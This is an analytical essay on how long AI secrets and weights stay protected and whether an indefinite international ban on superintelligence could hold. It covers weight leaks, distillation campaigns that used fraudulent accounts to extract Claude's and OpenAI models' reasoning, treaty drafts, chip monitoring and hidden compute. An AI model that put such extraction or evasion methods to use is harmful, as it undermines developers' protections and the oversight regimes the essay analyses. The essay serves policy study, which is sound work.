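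Most confirmed thefts and leaks of model weights have involved smaller companies or models that many people already had. In October 2022 intruders took source code and image models from NovelAI, a small American company. Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on a public forum. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that a customer's employee had leaked an old model. As of December 2026, no leading developer seems to have confirmed the theft of its most advanced model's weights.

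### Training on a rival's answers

The largest losses that companies reported in 2026 came through queries to their models rather than through files or people. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers with large networks of accounts. MiniMax made 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot 3.4 million, while DeepSeek, whose R1 had caused the most alarm, made only about 150,000.

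Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produced examples for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival can start copying a model's behaviour the day it goes on sale, however well the company protects its offices and servers.

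Distillation is closest to reverse engineering, because the rival examines a product that the holder sells. But it copies what the model does and reveals little about how the holder made it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation is legal in itself, although it may break the holder's terms of use.

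The three American security agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, a claim that outsiders cannot easily check. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of the Reuters review, reports that sources in the Chinese industry also credit better algorithms and model designs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on their supply of chips. But it says that it traced each campaign through technical records such as network addresses, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same users.

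OpenAI made a similar accusation on 30 September 2026. It said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot had earlier denied building its models by distillation (International Business Times UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

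Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. After such a cut, a campaign like MiniMax's would still yield 130,000 to 1.3 million exchanges. Even a few thousand answers can be useful. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train one of Alibaba's models.

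Anthropic can also count only the campaigns it detects. According to unconfirmed press reports, Chinese companies responded to its safeguards by turning to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. If so, one company's defences do little to protect the industry unless its competitors have equally good ones.

### The methods that have not leaked

These cases make AI secrets look very short-lived, but in nearly all of them the secret got out. Outsiders don't know how many methods the companies still keep secret, and any estimate of how long AI secrets last depends heavily on that number.

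Suppose that five methods each became public after four months. That is five losses in 1.7 years of combined secrecy, or three per year, and an average lifetime of four months. The public evidence would be the same if the companies also held fifteen methods that had each stayed secret for two years. But the five losses would then be spread over 31.7 years of secrecy, and the average lifetime would be more than six years if the rate of loss is constant.

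Some evidence suggests that companies hold secrets of this kind. OpenAI has apparently never published the details it left out of the GPT-4 report, though outsiders have made plausible guesses and the model is now obsolete. Closed models have also stayed ahead of open ones for years. Unpublished methods may explain part of that lead, but the companies that make closed models also have more chips, and nobody has separated the two causes.

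### Cheaper training and automated research

Outsiders find it easier to rediscover a method when they can afford to test their guesses. Researchers keep improving how they train models, so the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year by some factor $g$. If it starts at $C_0$, then after $t$ years it is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}.$$

Estimates of $g$ range from about 3 to about 60. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed to reach a given performance had halved roughly every eight months, which makes $g$ a little under 3. If $g$ is 3, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in about four years, even if chips got no cheaper. If $g$ is 60, the same drop would take just over a year.

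The high figure is from a quick analysis that Aaron Scher published in late 2025. He compared models that reached the same test scores in different years, so his estimate includes what later developers gained from better data and the answers of stronger models. That probably makes it the more relevant figure for a company catching up with a leader it can observe, but less relevant to a group working alone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) also found that many of the historical gains appear only in large training runs, and that progress for small models had been far slower. A small test can therefore miss an idea that would work at full scale, which protects some methods from groups with few chips.

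AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them. If they let a company test ten times as many ideas, its chance of independently finding a rival's method should rise, though by less than ten times if chips are the bottleneck or the ideas resemble each other. Companies using similar systems might also come up with the same ideas at about the same time, as people searching for software flaws with AI already do. A company that needs fewer human researchers has fewer people who can leave or talk, but an intruder could take over an AI system that has access to its research.

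Intrusion has also become much cheaper, as OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel showed. Linux runs most of the computers that train AI. Spy agencies could always afford such attacks, so the lower price matters more for smaller groups, once models with similar skill are free to download.

Defenders can use the same models, as OpenAI did, to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. They can also use AI to monitor for unusual traffic around the clock. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly companies install fixes and how early they get access to the strongest models. Better defences should protect weights most, because a thief has to break into a particular system and then move a huge file out of it. They should do less to protect algorithmic secrets, which a researcher can describe to a new employer from memory.

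## Does the record show that an indefinite AI ban would fail?

Few technical secrets have lasted for generations once rich rivals wanted them, so someone might conclude that an indefinite ban on advanced AI must fail. The full argument has four premises.

1. The ban must keep the knowledge needed to build prohibited systems from everyone able to use it.
2. Over a century, theft, leaks or independent invention will almost certainly give someone that knowledge.
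3. Nobody can take knowledge back once it is out.
4. Nothing else would stop people from using it.

No writer seems to have defended the whole argument in this form, though several have defended something close to it. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively cease. He compares research to sand poured into a box. The place where the sand is poured determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. A ban on advanced AI tries to keep one corner empty. Bostrom would expect better tools and indirect routes to make a neglected technology so easy to develop that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

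Bostrom offered this as a conjecture and described how it could be false. A technology might be possible but too hard for anyone ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, which is what a permanent ban would aim for. The conjecture also has no deadline, so it could be true even if a ban held for five hundred years. Bostrom also notes that people who obtain a capability need not use it.

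The blogger Scott Alexander has more practical doubts, hardly any of which depend on someone stealing a secret. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he argues that treaties break down, that governments would hide some of their chips, and that chips and methods will improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous system. He also worries that a long delay would leave the world exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which AI might help prevent. He thinks this last concern would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still "decades and not centuries".

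### Proposals for long restrictions

The most detailed draft of a long ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a treaty against AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. It would prohibit training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs above $10^{22}$. Owners of more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

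Article VIII of the draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The treaty would last indefinitely under Article XV, although a country could leave with twelve months' notice if it gave up its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues would lift the ban after years of successful research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, provided other conditions were also met. They say this could take decades, as Barnett and Scher had also estimated, and concede that keeping the treaty going for as long as necessary "may not be practical".

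The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a shorter delay, called Plan A, in which the United States and China put off superintelligence until 2040. It also includes a stricter Plan S, which people discussing the scenario describe as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. In these proposals, an indefinite ban has no fixed end date, but its supporters hope to lift it.

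### Knowledge that is already public

A ban that depended on keeping modern AI methods secret would fail, because anyone can already read how transformers work and how DeepSeek trained R1. None of these proposals relies mainly on secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposes the most openness. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he lists "total research transparency" among Plan A's principles, so that AI projects would stop keeping their methods secret. A leaked method could not break such an agreement, because the method would already be public.

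Scher and colleagues also start from chips and inspection, but they expect limits on chips to weaken as methods improve. Their research restrictions therefore aim to prevent new discoveries rather than hide old ones. The plan would still involve some secrecy. Each country would need secure channels for reporting and containing accidental forbidden discoveries, and whoever read the reports would learn of those discoveries. Companies would also still hold methods they had never published. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects protection of those methods to delay violators at first but to give no lasting assurance.

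One reader of *AI 2040* argued online that limits on data centres alone might not be enough, because researchers would probably discover and publish a method that needs few chips. The reader wanted researchers vetted and sworn to secrecy, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know the method, and each could secretly use it. Secrecy might keep the method from criminals and small states, but not from the two governments best able to break the ban.

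A ban therefore has to keep new methods that need much less computing power away from people with unmonitored chips, but it doesn't have to keep all the relevant knowledge from everyone.

### Fewer people looking

Past secrets usually ended because somebody funded the search for them, as Stalin did for the bomb and Colbert did for mirrors. The Defense Science Board task force likewise wrote that outsiders easily rediscover some technical information once a capable group "decides it is worthwhile to do so". When few people were looking, even an idea as simple as the Chamberlens' forceps stayed hidden for a century.

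A ban that nearly every country joined would cut funding for AI research and the number of people doing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical. Scher guesses that if the research became a crime, effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Scientists have accepted such limits before. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with spliced DNA, and from 1994 an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

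Violators would also lose the leader's work as a source of ideas. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, and needs twelve months to catch up if the leader stops. Gan derived the 81% from the gap and the catch-up time, which he took from a scenario, so the figure is illustrative rather than measured.

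But a ban would increase the reward for breaking it, since a lone violator would have no competitors. Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had taken less computing power than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. A violator would find it harder to hide the later stage, when ideas are tested in large models and often fail, because those tests take many more chips.

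Scher's estimate of effort also assumes that people must do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a violator needs only a copy of such a system and some hidden chips. The project would have fewer potential whistleblowers on staff, and whistleblowers are among Scher's best hopes for detecting secret projects. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

Even if nobody broke the ban, research in neighbouring fields would continue, and robotics engineers, mathematicians or neuroscientists could accidentally discover something useful for general AI. Scher and colleagues would let officials extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if these began to look dangerous. Alexander thinks that stopping this kind of progress completely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic progress.

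### The arithmetic of a century

A constant 1% chance of loss each year sounds small, but it leaves a secret only a 37% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance, the yearly figure $h$ has to be

$$h = 1-0.9^{1/100} \approx 0.00105,$$

or about 0.1%. The table compares these with rates from the evidence on secrets.

| Yearly chance of loss | Where it comes from | Lasts 15 years | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 100 years |
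|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Needed for a 90% chance over a century | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| 0.4% | Grimes's low leak rate, with 1,000 holders and no rivals | 94% | 89% | 67% |
| 1% | Chosen for illustration | 86% | 74% | 37% |
| 2.5% | Clancy's rate for ordinary scientific ideas | 68% | 47% | 8% |
| 5.7% | RAND's rate for rediscovery of software flaws | 41% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 20% | Defense Science Board's average life of five years | 4% | 0.1% | Practically never |

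None of the measured rates is low enough to keep a secret for a century. Even at Grimes's low leak rate, a secret could last that long only if no more than about 250 people held it and no outsider was looking for it. With 5,000 holders, roughly the technical staff of the leading AI companies, the yearly risk of a leak would be about 2% at his low rate and 70% at his high one.

But these rates come from settings where people were free to search. If a ban reduced rediscovery in proportion to Scher's guess about effort, RAND's annual rate of 5.7% would fall to between 0.06% and 0.6%, and a secret's chance of lasting a century would rise to between 56% and 94%. Nobody knows whether rediscovery would fall that much, and AI tools seem to have made software flaws several times easier to rediscover since RAND's study. Judging by the historical record, a secret that well-funded rivals want is nearly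 certain to be lost within a century. The record is much weaker evidence about knowledge that almost everyone has agreed not to seek, because governments have rarely tried such agreements.

### Skills that nobody uses

Skills that go unused during an AI ban might be lost, even though papers would survive. American engineers lost the ability to make the warhead material Fogbank in eleven years. The skill of running very large clusters of chips is likely to fade because few companies have it.

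Chipmaking might be even harder to revive. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country trying to break the ban might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against proposing this so that people could keep using existing AI systems.

Their choice would also preserve many of the skills, because companies would still run large data centres and engineers could train medium-sized models with approved methods. Unlike a weapons designer's judgment, training software is easy to copy exactly. A copied AI system could explain the methods to a beginner or write the code itself.

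Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems were not obviously able to speed up AI research much by themselves. Newer systems do part of that research, so a ban that began today would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI skills would probably fade more slowly than nuclear weapons skills would under a similar ban, unless the AI ban also closed the chip factories.

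### Chips in place of secrets

The general ideas behind nuclear weapons have been public for decades, yet only nine countries have the weapons. Plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to make, and inspectors look for them. Many governments that could probably have built a bomb also chose not to. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It now has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their draft on it.

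The AI ban that Scher and colleagues propose would have to meet a stricter standard than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because they consider a single unauthorised superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea all built their first bombs after the treaty took effect in 1970, and the world has lived with each of them. Four new nuclear states in 56 years is a rate of about 7% a year, and at that rate the chance of a century with no newcomers is below 0.1%. However, the first three countries had not joined the treaty when they built their bombs, and North Korea left before its first test. A ban that every capable country joined and stayed in might do better.

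The bigger difference is in the materials. Physicists cannot cut the plutonium needed for a bomb by two-thirds every year, but AI researchers have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of capability about that fast. At half its theoretical speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would take about four years to do $10^{24}$ operations. After two years of threefold improvements, it could train an equally capable model in just over five months. The time until the same model needs only $10^{22}$ operations, below which the draft requires no approval, is

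$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}.$$

A single big idea can shorten this. The transformer alone is thought to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

Thousands of researchers with plenty of chips achieved that pace, and a ban would take away many of the researchers and chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, using a model in which researchers need chips to test their ideas, an assumption described in the paper as contestable. If it is right, limiting chips also slows the improvement of methods.

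The effect on the treaty depends on how much progress slows when research effort falls. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its pace, so cutting the computing to a quarter would halve the pace. The table applies that square-root rule to all research effort and compares it with a rule in which pace is proportional to effort. The times show how long methods would take to become a hundred times more efficient.

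| Research effort that remains | Pace falls in proportion | Pace falls with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 13 years |
| 1% | About 420 years | 42 years |

These figures leave out sudden breakthroughs and research by hidden AI systems, so the true times could be much shorter. But officials could lower the thresholds as methods improved. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

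Estimates of how long hidden chips would take to matter also differ widely. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan is less optimistic. In his model, both countries double their computing power every six months during a pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that cheated could catch up. In his main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains by cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last 31.8 months. Gan assumed the values behind these figures, so the exact months mean little. But his reasoning implies that a long ban should limit how many chips countries have, as well as how they use them.

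### How a ban could end

The knowledge could get out without ending the ban. Someone would still have to want to use it, obtain enough chips and escape detection for long enough to finish. Suppose every method is public and somebody makes a serious attempt $a$ times a year. If governments stop a share $s$ of the attempts, the yearly chance that one succeeds is roughly

$$h = a(1-s).$$

If someone attempted to break the ban once a decade, governments would have to stop about 99% of attempts to give it a 90% chance of lasting a century. They would have to stop only about 77% to give it a 50% chance of lasting thirty years.

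The draft by Scher and colleagues allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes to stop an attempt. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous, so the threat might not deter the governments best able to cheat.

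A ban could also collapse for political reasons, even if the secrets were kept. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019. Alexander cites the treaties limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which lasted a few decades until the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which by his count barely lasted two years.

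He chose treaties that ended. Others have lasted much longer, even though some countries broke them. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The Geneva Protocol, which prohibits poison gas in war, is more than a hundred years old, but Italy broke it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, as did Iraq in the 1980s.

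The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a better record. It forbids countries to put nuclear weapons into orbit, and no country is known to have done so in almost sixty years. An AI ban that lasted that long would satisfy most people who propose AI restrictions. But governments have had little reason to want warheads in orbit, and they would have strong reasons to want a forbidden AI system unless their leaders believed it would endanger them too.
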